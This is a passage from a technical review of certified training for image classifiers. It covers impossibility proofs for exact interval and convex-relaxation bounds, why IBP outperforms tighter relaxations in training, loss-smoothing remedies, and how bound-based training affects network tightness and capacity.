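A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions and is affine on each. The function max(x, y) has a kink along the diagonal x = y. The boundaries where neurons switch either run along the diagonal or meet it at finitely many points, so some point on the diagonal has a small box around it that no other boundary enters. Within this box, each neuron is always on, always off, or switches exactly at x = y. If the box is small enough, interval bounds show which neurons never switch. Shifting both inputs by the same amount, or scaling both by the same positive factor, does the same to their maximum, so we can assume the box contains the unit square.

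**Reduce the network to one layer.** A neuron that never switches is affine, so we can merge it into the weights around it. All remaining neurons switch where z = x − y equals 0. A sum of ReLUs of multiples of z always simplifies to γz + αReLU(z) for some numbers γ and α. For example,

3ReLU(2z) + ReLU(−z) = −z + 7ReLU(z),

since both sides equal 6z when z is positive and −z when it is negative. Applying another ReLU to such an expression gives an expression of the same form. Baader and colleagues prove that these replacements never loosen the triangle bounds. Repeating them layer by layer leaves

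b + px + qy + αReLU(x − y),

and if the original network had exact bounds, this one must have them too.

The simplified network must still equal max(x, y). At x = y = 0 the output is 0, so b = 0. Where x is below y the output is y, so p = 0 and q = 1. Where x is above y the output is x, so α = 1. The simplified network is therefore the usual encoding, y + ReLU(x − y). Its triangle bound on the unit square is 3/2 instead of 1, which contradicts the assumption that the bounds are exact. So no finite encoding of max has exact triangle bounds on every box.

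The result extends to IBP and DeepPoly, which are never tighter than the triangle relaxation. The proof also shows that on a square box with side length s where the reduction works, the upper bound is at least s/2 too high. So if a network's error is at most δ on every box, the reduction can only work on square boxes with side length at most 2δ.

### Multi-neuron relaxations and deeper networks

A multi-neuron relaxation is exact for the usual encoding of max(x, y). On the unit square, Mao and colleagues add to the triangle relaxation the constraint

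ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y,

which links the neuron to the second pixel. When y is high, x − y cannot be large. Adding y to both sides shows that the maximum is at most 1.

This works because the network has only one hidden layer. A layerwise relaxation of a deeper network takes the convex hull of the first layer's possible outputs and passes this set to the next layer. The hull may contain points that no input produces, and the later layers may reach their minimum or maximum at one of them.

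Mao and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using four more ReLUs.

The first layer can produce any point in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and any point on the line segments from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The output is never below 1 on this set. But the set's convex hull also contains (1, 1), the midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 2), where the output would be 0. Every layerwise relaxation therefore returns a lower bound of 0 or less, even if it treats all the neurons in each layer jointly.

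Multiplying the output weights by a large enough number makes the error as large as we like. The error can also be large relative to the true range. For any chosen number, Mao and colleagues construct a network whose output varies by at most 1 but whose bounds are further apart than that number.

Treating several layers jointly does not solve the problem in general. Suppose a relaxation can treat 99% of a network's layers jointly. We can insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged between the first layer of the example and the rest of it. With enough of them, no jointly treated group contains layers from both parts, and the convex hull again includes the unreachable points. The same argument works for any fixed share below 100%. Mao and colleagues extend these results to other activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, and provide machine-checked proofs in Lean.

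This failure is less severe than the one for max(x, y), because it is shown only for a particular network. Another network for the same function may have exact bounds under the multi-neuron relaxation, whereas the triangle relaxation is inexact on some box for every network that encodes max(x, y).

### Adding neurons or splitting the input

Mao and colleagues prove that such a network always exists for any one input region. Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of the output y on the region. The remedy is to add a final stage,

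m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n),

which raises anything below m to m and lowers anything above n to n. True outputs already lie between m and n, so the stage doesn't change them. In the example, m = 1 and n = 2. A joint relaxation of the two new ReLUs shows that their difference lies between 0 and 1, so the final bounds are exactly 1 and 2.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical for verifying a network, because adding the stage requires the exact bounds that the verifier is supposed to find.

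They also present it as something that single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve, but that comparison is misleading. The impossibility theorem for max(x, y) requires exact bounds on all boxes, whereas the added stage gives exact bounds on one chosen region. For a single region, nested ReLUs can do the same job with plain IBP. On the unit square, the network

1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y))

equals max(x, y), and IBP gives it the exact interval [0, 1]. Its bounds are wrong on smaller boxes, as they were for |x|. The real advantage of multi-neuron relaxations is that a single network for max(x, y) can have exact bounds on every box.

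The other remedy is to split the input region without changing the network. Mao and colleagues prove that the strongest layerwise relaxation is exact if each piece remains convex after every layer. In their example, splitting on the signs of the two first-layer neurons' inputs gives four pieces, which the first layer maps to the triangle, two line segments and the point (0, 0). The lowest output is 1 on the triangle and on each segment, and 2 at the point, so the combined lower bound is exactly 1.

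Branch and bound already splits regions in this way, usually with single-neuron relaxations to bound the pieces. Mao and colleagues prove that the multi-neuron relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case, and it can need far fewer. To bound the maximum of 21 pixels, encoded as a chain of 20 ReLUs, it needs no splits, while a verifier that splits until every neuron is stable ends up with 2²⁰ pieces, about a million.

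That comparison favours the multi-neuron relaxation, because a practical verifier stops splitting as soon as its bounds are tight enough to give an answer. With a good splitting order, the number of subproblems for this chain grows only linearly with its length. Each multi-neuron bound also takes more computation, and the strongest one takes a great deal of it in a large network.

### Exact bounds and arbitrarily small errors

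These impossibility results are compatible with the interval universal approximation theorem, even though that theorem covers both |x| and max(x, y). The theorem allows a different network for each error δ, while a precise analysis needs one finite network with no error.

A sequence of networks for |x| shows how the error can shrink without disappearing. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into n slices. For the k-th slice, let Rₖ(x) be a step that climbs from 0 at x = (k − 1)/n to 1 at x = k/n. The network is

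(1/n) · Σₖ clip(Rₖ(x) + Rₖ(−x)), with clip(v) = 1 − ReLU(1 − v).

The network uses 5n ReLUs and computes |x| exactly for x between −1 and 1. Capping each slice at 1 stops IBP from counting that slice twice when a box extends far enough on both sides of zero. Only a slice that the box partly reaches can cause an error.

With two slices, IBP returns the exact range [0, ½] on the box [−½, ½], where the one-slice network returned [0, 1]. But it also returns [0, ½] on [−¼, ¼], where the true range is [0, ¼]. With n slices, the largest error on any box is 1/(2n), which is 0.05 for 10 slices (50 ReLUs) and 0.005 for 100 slices (500 ReLUs). The error stays above zero for every finite n, as Mirman and colleagues' theorem implies.

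The exact bounds of Hwang and colleagues are no counterexample, because they hold only for floating-point inputs.

### Why classification does not need exact bounds

In the two-pixel example, a certificate only needs an upper bound on the dog score, max(x, y), that is below the cat score of 1.2. The IBP upper bound for the clipped network 1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)) is at most 1 on every box in the unit square. IBP therefore certifies the cat everywhere in the square, although many of its bounds on the dog score are inexact.

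The certifiable classifiers of Wang and colleagues rely on the same slack, because δ only has to be smaller than the original classifier's smallest distance from the decision threshold over all the perturbation balls. The closer the original classifier comes to the threshold, the smaller δ must be and the larger the network may have to be.

Mirman and colleagues argue that their impossibility theorems help explain the gap between certified and standard accuracy. The three-point theorem gives little support for this, because it needs perturbation balls that come arbitrarily close to touching, and the images in standard benchmarks are much further apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels. It was 0.212 on CIFAR-10 and 0.737 on MNIST, so balls around the closest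 pair would touch at radii of 0.106 and about 0.37. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, or 0.031, is only 30% of the touching radius. The MNIST radius of 0.3 is much closer, at 81%, yet certified training does well on MNIST.

With this separation, bounds can be inexact and still certify robustness. Yang and colleagues define a two-class score by subtracting an image's distance to one class from its distance to the other, then dividing by the smallest distance between the classes. The score's absolute value is at least 1 at every training image. If the two classes were 0.212 apart, a change of 8/255 to each pixel could move the score by at most 0.30, so it would stay at least 0.70 from the threshold of zero. IBP bounds for a network that approximates this score could be off by almost 0.70 and still certify every training image.

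A classifier based on pixel distances may do badly on new images, so this calculation does not show that high certified test accuracy is possible. Yang and colleagues also found that test images were at least 0.220 from any CIFAR-10 training image with a different label. This rules out near-duplicates with different labels, but a test image may still be far from the training images of its own class.

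The impossibility theorems do not rule out that CNN7, a seven-layer network, could reach a higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than training has achieved so far. The theorems for deep networks set no minimum size for a given error, and the limit for one hidden layer does not apply to CNN7. The theorems could still matter if networks of realistic size cannot bring their bounds close enough to the true range.

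## Is the limit what networks can express or what training can find?

Tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for more functions than IBP can. If certified training were limited because IBP can bound too few functions exactly, training with a tighter relaxation should produce better networks. In practice, IBP, the loosest relaxation, has usually produced the best ones.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks on bounds from five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used in its training. Besides IBP and DeepPoly, which they call CROWN, they tested three others:

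- hBox, which tracks exact expressions through affine layers and stable neurons but uses plain intervals for unstable ones;
- DeepZ, which encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines;
- CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP for the hidden layers and DeepPoly only for the final bounds.

They measured tightness by certifying an ordinarily trained MNIST network at many radii and taking the area under the resulting curve. The last two columns give certified accuracies for small convolutional networks.

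| Training relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

This order of tightness depends on the network. On the IBP-trained MNIST network, IBP certified 86.8% of images, while DeepZ and DeepPoly each certified at most 47%. On the networks trained with DeepZ or DeepPoly, IBP certified fewer than 1%. Training fits a network to the relaxation used during training, so DeepPoly's poor result does not by itself show that better weights for DeepPoly existed.

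### A better solution that training missed

The comparison between hBox and IBP is cleaner because hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies. With a perfect optimiser, training on hBox could therefore never yield fewer certified images than training on IBP.

Gradient descent failed to find better weights that existed for the same architecture and relaxation. On the MNIST network, hBox certifies 86.8% of images with the IBP-trained weights, but training on hBox itself reached only 83.7%. On a fully connected network, the figures were 74.0% and 57.0%.

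Training minimises a loss on training images, but these figures measure certified accuracy on test images, so weights that do better on the test could in principle have a higher training loss. Results from other training settings make it unlikely that this is the full explanation. When Jovanović and colleagues changed the starting weights, the learning rate or the weight penalty, hBox's certified accuracy on the convolutional network ranged from 69.0% to 85.9%, while IBP's stayed between 85.7% and 86.8%. Halving the learning rate brought hBox within a point of IBP. DeepPoly stayed between 67% and 71% throughout, so its lower accuracy is harder to fix by tuning these settings.

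### Jumps in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues trace the difficulty to two properties of the bounds as functions of the network's weights. The first is continuity. Gradient descent uses only the local slope, so it cannot account for sudden jumps in the bounds.

A single neuron can produce one. Let the output be 1 + ReLU(x + w), where the input x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest true output is 1, and IBP returns exactly this value. Suppose we train w to raise this lower bound, as we would for the score of the correct class.

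DeepPoly can use either 0 or the neuron's input v as the lower bound, and here it picks the one that leaves the smaller area between its upper and lower lines. When w is at most 0, it picks 0, and the bound on the output is 1. When w is above 0, it picks v, whose lowest value is w − 1, and the bound on the output is w. So as w rises past zero, the bound falls from 1 to almost 0, although the network has barely changed. The bound's slope is 0 on one side of the drop and 1 on the other, so the gradient doesn't indicate the drop from either side.

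hBox has jumps where a neuron becomes stable. Take two identical neurons, ReLU(x + w), and subtract one from the other. The difference is always 0. While the neurons are unstable, hBox gives each its own interval from 0 to 1 + w, so its lower bound on the difference is −(1 + w). This approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons are always on, their expressions cancel, and the bound jumps to 0.

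Jumps in the bounds can sharply reduce certified accuracy, as an experiment by Jovanović and colleagues shows. They widened every IBP interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount at both ends, and compared this with versions that always widened the intervals by less, but by amounts that jumped as the bounds changed. With a maximum widening of 1, the fixed version reached 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST, averaged over four runs. A version with few jumps reached 81.8%, but the version with the most jumps reached only 57.0%. When the widening was at most 0.01, the jumps did no harm.

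### Curved and unstable losses

The second property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the output bounds become when the first layer's weights shift by a small amount δ. IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ has no jumps, but its bounds curve. It uses the lines λv and λ(v − l), with slope λ = u/(u − l), and that slope itself changes with the weights. For the single neuron above, λ = (1 + w)/2 and the lower bound on the output is

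1 + λ(w − 1) = (1 + w²)/2.

This bound is at its worst, ½, when w = 0. Its slope there is zero, so gradient descent starting at that point would not move.

In a deeper network these ratios multiply. Jovanović and colleagues define sensitivity as the degree of the polynomials needed to write the bounds as fractions in δ. For IBP and hBox it is 1. For DeepZ and DeepPoly, with M neurons per layer, it can be as high as

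2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹,

where B is the number of ReLU-and-affine pairs after the second affine layer. For a network with five affine layers and 400 neurons per layer, B is 3 and the formula gives more than a trillion. This is an upper limit on a degree, which says little about how many places there are for training to get stuck.

IBP is the only one of the five relaxations with neither defect, which fits its first place. The two defects predict the rest of the ranking less well. CROWN-IBP has both and DeepZ only one, yet CROWN-IBP did better on all six combinations of dataset and network, possibly because its sensitivity grows more slowly with depth. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the relaxations, but removing one defect often introduced another or loosened the bounds, and no modified version beat IBP.

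Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, give a related explanation based on the smoothness of the loss. They trained on CIFAR-10 while gradually raising the radius from zero to 8/255. Early on, the tighter relaxations had lower losses (0.85 for CAP, which is equivalent to DeepZ, and 1.20 for CROWN-IBP) than IBP (1.64). By the end, IBP had the lowest loss. In between, the losses of CAP and CROWN-IBP varied much more than IBP's along the direction of each step, and their successive gradients agreed less. Since the reversal appears in the training loss, poor generalisation cannot be the main cause.

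Lee and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much the gradient can change from one step to the next. Two of its three terms involve the slopes of the linear bounds with respect to the input pixels. One grows with how fast those slopes change as the weights change, and the other with how much that rate differs between steps. IBP's bounds are constants with no slope, so both terms are zero. The proof compares only upper limits, so it does not show that the other relaxations must behave badly. Jovanović and colleagues object that it also assumes a continuity that hBox, DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP lack.

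To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues designed a variant of CROWN-IBP that sets more of the slopes in its bounds to zero. The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for their shallower network, calculated from the reported errors.

| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CAP | Smoother variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% | 50.58% |
| 4/255 | 37.20% | 35.53% | 38.12% | 38.48% |
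| 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% | 30.30% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% | 22.13% |

The smoother variant beats IBP at every radius, though by little more than a point at 8/255. At 2/255, both older tight relaxations beat IBP by at least five points with ordinary gradient descent. Jovanović and colleagues likewise found that IBP's advantage rarely appears on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. The paradox appears mostly at large radii, probably because more neurons are then unstable, and unstable neurons cause the jumps and changing slopes.

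### Smoothing the loss

If a rough loss is the obstacle, smoothing it should let the tighter relaxations win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss L at weights θ with its average over random changes to those weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), with e drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

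They prove that, for any loss that does not grow too fast, the average is continuous and has derivatives of every order. For the single neuron above, averaging with σ = 0.1 turns DeepPoly's sudden drop into a slope. The bound becomes about 0.85 at w = −0.1, 0.54 at w = 0 and 0.27 at w = 0.1. The gradient now reflects the drop, so gradient descent can move away from it. The loss stays rough if σ is too small, but a σ that is too large flattens the minima that training is meant to reach.

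Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues approximate it in two ways. PGPE draws many random changes e to the weights θ, compares the loss at θ + e and θ − e for each, and combines the results into one step towards lower loss. It doesn't need the gradient of the bounds. Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights.

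Training with PGPE instead of ordinary gradients changed the ranking of the relaxations on CNN3, a network with only 5,000 to 7,000 weights. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, DeepPoly rose from 66.69% to 74.28% certified accuracy and hBox from 57.86% to 70.52%, while IBP fell from 77.23% to 74.00%. DeepPoly beat IBP under PGPE in all four settings tested, including CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255. But at the larger radius on each dataset, IBP with ordinary gradients still had the best result. Balauca and colleagues certified every network with the same complete verifier, so the verifier does not explain the ranking.

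The PGPE results are also hard to interpret because, unlike the ordinary runs, they started from adversarially trained weights. In one MNIST experiment, the starting network already had a certified accuracy of 94.02%. PGPE with DeepPoly raised this to 94.19% with the usual number of samples and to 94.50% with four times as many. Some of DeepPoly's apparent advantage may therefore come from the starting weights.

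RGS gives a fairer test because its runs used the same starting scheme and schedule as ordinary training. The table shows certified accuracies at small radii.

| Network (weights) | Benchmark, radius | IBP | DeepPoly | DeepPoly with RGS | Mixed loss (MTL-IBP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN3-tiny (1,100) | MNIST, 0.1 | 82.46% | 68.47% | 82.66% | |
| CNN3 (5,200) | MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.88% | |
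| CNN3 (6,800) | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 41.14% | |
| CNN5 (166,000) | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 95.95% | 97.15% | 96.25% |
| CNN5 (281,000) | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.16% | 54.91% | 53.81% |
| CNN5-L (1.25 million) | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | | | 59.34% | 56.36% |
| CNN5 (1.17 million) | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 13.92% | | 19.73% | 18.07% |

On the smallest network, RGS added 14 points to DeepPoly without changing the architecture or the relaxation, which is strong evidence that ordinary training had stopped well short of what the network could do. On CNN5 for CIFAR-10, RGS added less than two points, and DeepPoly was almost eight points ahead of IBP even without RGS. Balauca and colleagues say that the advantages of smoothing grow with depth, but their figures show this more clearly for the advantages of tightness.

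It is also unclear why RGS works. Averaging gradients cannot capture a jump, because the jump does not affect the gradients on either side. For the single neuron at w = 0, half the shifted copies have slope 0 and half have slope 1, so RGS estimates a slope of ½. The truly smoothed bound has a slope of about −3.5 there, so RGS would push w in the wrong direction. Its success on real networks must therefore come partly from effects other than removing jumps, perhaps steadier gradients. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that the known defects may not be the only causes of the paradox.

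### Cost and large radii

PGPE with DeepPoly took 304 GPU-hours to train the 5,200-weight CNN3 on MNIST. RGS is up to 40 times faster, but training CNN5 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, at 2.2 GPU-hours each, still comes to about 350 GPU-hours. On a single GPU of the same type, IBP training takes one hour and the mixed loss just over three. Most of the compute goes to DeepPoly, since RGS only doubles it. The largest network trained this way, CNN5-L, has 1.25 million weights. CNN7, which has 17.2 million on CIFAR-10, was too large to train with this method.

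Smoothing has not yet made tight relaxations competitive at 8/255. On CNN5, DeepPoly with RGS reached 25.25% certified accuracy, compared with 29.12% for IBP and 29.62% for the mixed loss. The DeepPoly network fell behind because it was less robust. It was already easy to certify, since its accuracy under attack was 25.93%, which leaves only 0.7 points undecided. This counts against the suggestion by Balauca and colleagues that large radii call for stronger regularisation than DeepPoly provides, so that the network becomes easy to certify. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) does find that IBP training regularises networks strongly.

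Training with DeepPoly and RGS gave 29.25% when it started from IBP-trained weights, four points more than from the usual start. Training from the usual start therefore failed to find better weights that existed. However, the extra training improved on the IBP weights by only 0.13 points. At this radius, there is evidence that optimisation failed, but no evidence that a much better solution exists under a tight relaxation.

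### What better optimisation could gain

Optimisation difficulty is the best explanation for why IBP outperforms tighter relaxations. Limited expressivity would favour the tighter relaxations, and the hBox comparison rules it out as the reason hBox trained worse. The evidence is good for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights but sparse above a million. Nobody has run the test with DeepPoly and smoothing on CNN7, the architecture behind the best certified accuracies of ReLU networks.

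It is less certain whether better optimisation would close the gap to adversarial training. On CNN5-L at 2/255, DeepPoly with RGS beat the mixed loss by three points. The same gain on CNN7 would close between a third and two-fifths of the gap between certified students and their adversarially trained teachers. But CNN7 is 14 times as large, so the gain may not carry over, and the results at 8/255 give no reason to expect a similar gain at that radius. Limited expressivity could still explain the rest of the gap. Baader and colleagues expected tighter relaxations to widen the choice of useful networks if training could handle them, but they also proved that single-neuron relaxations cannot exactly bound even simple functions of several variables.

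Training on bounds tighter than DeepPoly's has so far brought little gain. On CNN3-tiny, Balauca and colleagues used PGPE to train on α-CROWN bounds, which adjust the slopes of DeepPoly's lower lines to tighten the result. Certified accuracy was 85.15%, compared with 85.00% for DeepPoly under PGPE. That difference of 15 test images is too small to mean much, and Balauca and colleagues ran only one step of slope adjustment to save time.

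Training on multi-neuron bounds would be a more direct test, because these relaxations avoid the limits of single-neuron ones. Mao and colleagues suggest that it may be more effective than current certified training, but leave practical algorithms to future work. PGPE needs no gradients, so it could in principle train with such bounds on very small networks. No published method appears to have done so, and De Palma still describes IBP as the method of choice in 2026. Computation time is a large part of the reason. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) computes joint bounds for only a small subset of neurons because doing so for all of them is too slow even for verification.

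## What does training on bounds do to a network's capacity?

IBP training keeps interval bounds tight by pushing the weights towards unusual sign patterns and switching many neurons off. Both effects reduce the network's usable capacity, the range of functions it can learn.

### Propagation tightness

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* measures the looseness of interval bounds with a ratio called propagation tightness. Its numerator is the radius of the smallest box that contains every output the network can produce from a given input box:

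tightness = radius of the smallest output box / radius of the IBP output box.

A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and a tightness near 0 means its intervals are far too wide. Doubling all the weights doesn't change this ratio, because both boxes grow by the same factor.

Networks without ReLUs, called linear networks, show where the looseness comes from. With weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and an input radius of ε for every input, the output radii are

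smallest box: |W₂W₁|ε

IBP box: |W₂||W₁|ε,

where the bars make every entry of a matrix positive. An input can reach an output along several paths, one through each hidden neuron. The smallest box adds up the paths before dropping the sign, so paths with opposite signs cancel. IBP drops the signs first, so nothing cancels. The two boxes are equal exactly when, for every pair of an input and an output, no two paths have opposite signs.

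Let x and y lie between −1 and 1, and let the hidden neurons compute

h₁ = 2x − y and h₂ = x − y.

Suppose the outputs are h₁ + h₂ = 3x − 2y and h₁ + 2h₂ = 4x − 3y. Every path from x is positive and every path from y is negative, so the condition holds. IBP bounds h₁ by [−3, 3] and h₂ by [−2, 2], which gives the true output ranges, [−5, 5] and [−7, 7].

Changing one sign makes the second output h₁ − 2h₂. The x terms cancel, leaving y, which ranges from −1 to 1. IBP still returns [−7, 7], so the tightness of this output is only 1/7.

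The condition is strict when every hidden neuron connects to every input and every output, because the signs in one row and one column of W₂W₁ then determine all the others. For a map from ten numbers to ten numbers, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely.

Even a simple pair of outputs such as x + y and x − y breaks this rule. IBP can still give exact bounds for the pair if one hidden neuron computes x + y, another computes x − y, and each feeds only its own output. Requiring exact bounds therefore limits how far outputs can share hidden neurons, though it doesn't rule out this function. A network of fixed size relies on that sharing to represent many patterns at once.

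For ReLU networks, the paper estimates tightness on a box around an image that is small enough that no neuron switches on or off. It removes the neurons that are off and treats the rest as a linear network. On a small MNIST network, this estimate differed from the exact tightness ratio by 2.2% at a radius of 0.1 and by less at smaller radii.

In the two-pixel example, the dog score is y + ReLU(x − y), and its tightness depends on whether a single neuron is on. When x is above y, the neuron is on and the score is y + (x − y). IBP counts y twice instead of cancelling it, so the tightness is ⅓. When x is below y, the neuron is off, the score is y, and the tightness is 1.

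### How tight trained networks are

IBP training can narrow its intervals by shrinking the weights or removing paths that cancel. Removing such paths raises tightness. For linear networks, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* proves that a small step that reduces the extra loss due to the interval bounds cannot lower tightness. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that the true output range changes much less than the IBP range when the weights change.

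Measurements on trained ReLU networks agree with the theorem. The table shows results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. COLT combines adversarial training with a tighter relaxation and uses no interval bounds. IBP-R adds a light penalty on interval bounds to adversarial training. The accuracies for these two methods come from earlier papers.

| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness, 8/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
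|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Ordinary accuracy falls at both radii as tightness rises. At 2/255, the IBP network is 18 points less accurate than the adversarially trained one and has the lowest certified accuracy of the four. So most of the tightness IBP training produces at this radius is unnecessary for certification. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy.

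SABR allows a more controlled test because its small box can be resized while everything else stays the same. On CNN7 at 2/255, shrinking the box lowered tightness. Ordinary and certified accuracy both rose until the box's radius was down to 40% of the full radius, by which point tightness had fallen below 0.5. Tightness depended mainly on the training box's size and much less on the radius at which the network was meant to be robust.

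In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods. At small radii, networks with higher certified accuracy always had lower tightness, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At large radii, tightness and certified accuracy had no clear relationship, and networks of similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

Networks with such low tightness need a strong verifier. The next table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that each of three verifiers could certify at 2/255 on networks that Mao and colleagues trained.

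| Training loss | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| Mixed (MTL-IBP) | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

Training with the mixed loss gives the highest certified accuracy, although IBP alone can certify the resulting network on almost none of the images. The mixed loss restricts the weights just enough for branch and bound to certify the network's predictions, whereas the IBP loss restricts them further, until IBP can certify them too.

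### Inactive and stable neurons

Switching neurons off is another way to tighten the bounds. If interval bounds place a neuron's input between l and u, the width of its output interval is

- u − l if the neuron is always on;
- u if it is unstable;
- 0 if it is always off.

An inactive neuron, one that stays off throughout the perturbation ball around an image, adds nothing to the width of later intervals. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that IBP training therefore favours inactive neurons. These neurons are hard to reactivate because their gradient on that image is zero.

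A CNN7 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had more active neurons with batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's inputs to a standard mean and variance. The share of inactive neurons fell from 90.57% to 75.90%, and the share that were always on rose from 7.37% to 21.30%. Ordinary accuracy rose from 42.64% to 48.28%, and certified accuracy from 30.09% to 34.42%. Batch normalisation also helps ordinary training, so the extra active neurons may not explain the whole gain.

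CROWN-IBP provides some support for the proposed mechanism. Its linear bounds are exact for neurons that are always on or always off, so training with it should favour inactive neurons less. Shi and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP kept about 19% of neurons on without the penalty they had designed to balance the two states.

These percentages overstate the loss of capacity, because a neuron that is inactive on one image may be active on another. Networks with ordinary training also leave most neurons inactive on any one image. Mao and colleagues define model utilisation as the share of neurons active on an unaltered image. With ordinary training, CNN7's utilisation was 35.79% on CIFAR-10 and 42.99% on MNIST.

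Shi and colleagues' figures imply a utilisation of 21.3% to 24.1% for their CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation, depending on how many unstable neurons are on. That is roughly two-thirds of the figure for ordinary training. Without batch normalisation, the ratio would be about a quarter or less. These ratios are approximate because the two teams trained their networks separately.

Low neuron utilisation is not always harmful. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP and TAPS, which uses IBP for the early layers and an attack for the rest, switched off more neurons than plain IBP but had higher ordinary and certified accuracy. Both methods kept more neurons on at a radius of 0.3 than at 0.1, while IBP did not. A good method may be one that can keep neurons on when the task requires them. On CIFAR-10, no certified method kept more neurons on at the larger radius,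 although adversarial training did.

Certified training also leaves very few unstable neurons, the ones that make branch and bound slow. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, Mao and colleagues estimated that between 0.97% and 1.26% of neurons were unstable in the IBP network, and between 1.53% and 3.42% in the MTL-IBP network. The lower figure in each range counts neurons whose state changed across random samples from the ball, and the upper figure comes from interval bounds. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC, a recent adversarial method.

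With so few neurons switching, the network is almost affine within each ball. It can still behave very differently on different images, so it loses less capacity than the small number of unstable neurons might suggest. The restriction may even help with some changes that training did not cover. Certified networks performed better than ordinarily trained ones on most of the corruptions that Mao and colleagues tested, such as blur and noise, but worse when the brightness changed.

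### Wider and deeper networks

If certified training leaves much of a network unused, a larger network might make up for it. However, larger networks also start with looser bounds. For a two-layer linear network with random normal weights and w hidden neurons, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* proves that the ratio of the expected radii is approximately

tightness ≈ √(π/(2w)).

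With 500 hidden neurons, tightness is about 0.056, and quadrupling the width halves it. Depth lowers tightness much more. If every hidden layer has 500 neurons, the tightness of a six-layer network is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. ReLUs help slightly because they switch off about half the neurons at the start, which raises the tightness of a wide two-layer network by a factor of about √2.

Better initial weights solve only part of this problem. Shi and colleagues calculated that a common initialization method widens the average interval 45-fold in a layer with 32,768 inputs. Their smaller initial weights keep the average width constant from layer to layer. But rescaling the weights does not change tightness, so training still has to remove the paths that cancel.

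Once training has removed them, width becomes useful. A narrow layer has to compress its input by mixing many values in each neuron. Compression suits images because they vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The paper considers data that vary in only k directions, chosen at random in a space with many more dimensions. A linear layer with k neurons can compress these data, and the next layer can restore every point exactly. For k = 100, however, IBP widens each interval by a factor of about 64, while the true range grows by a factor of about 8. A layer as wide as the input can copy every value without widening any interval.

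Experiments on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 showed the same difference between width and depth. With IBP training, the share of training images that IBP could certify kept rising as CNN7 was widened from half to 16 times its usual width, though the gains became smaller. When the network was deepened from 3 to 13 layers, the share peaked at 7 layers and then fell. Beyond 7 layers, tightness also rose again, which suggests that the loss was restricting the weights more heavily.

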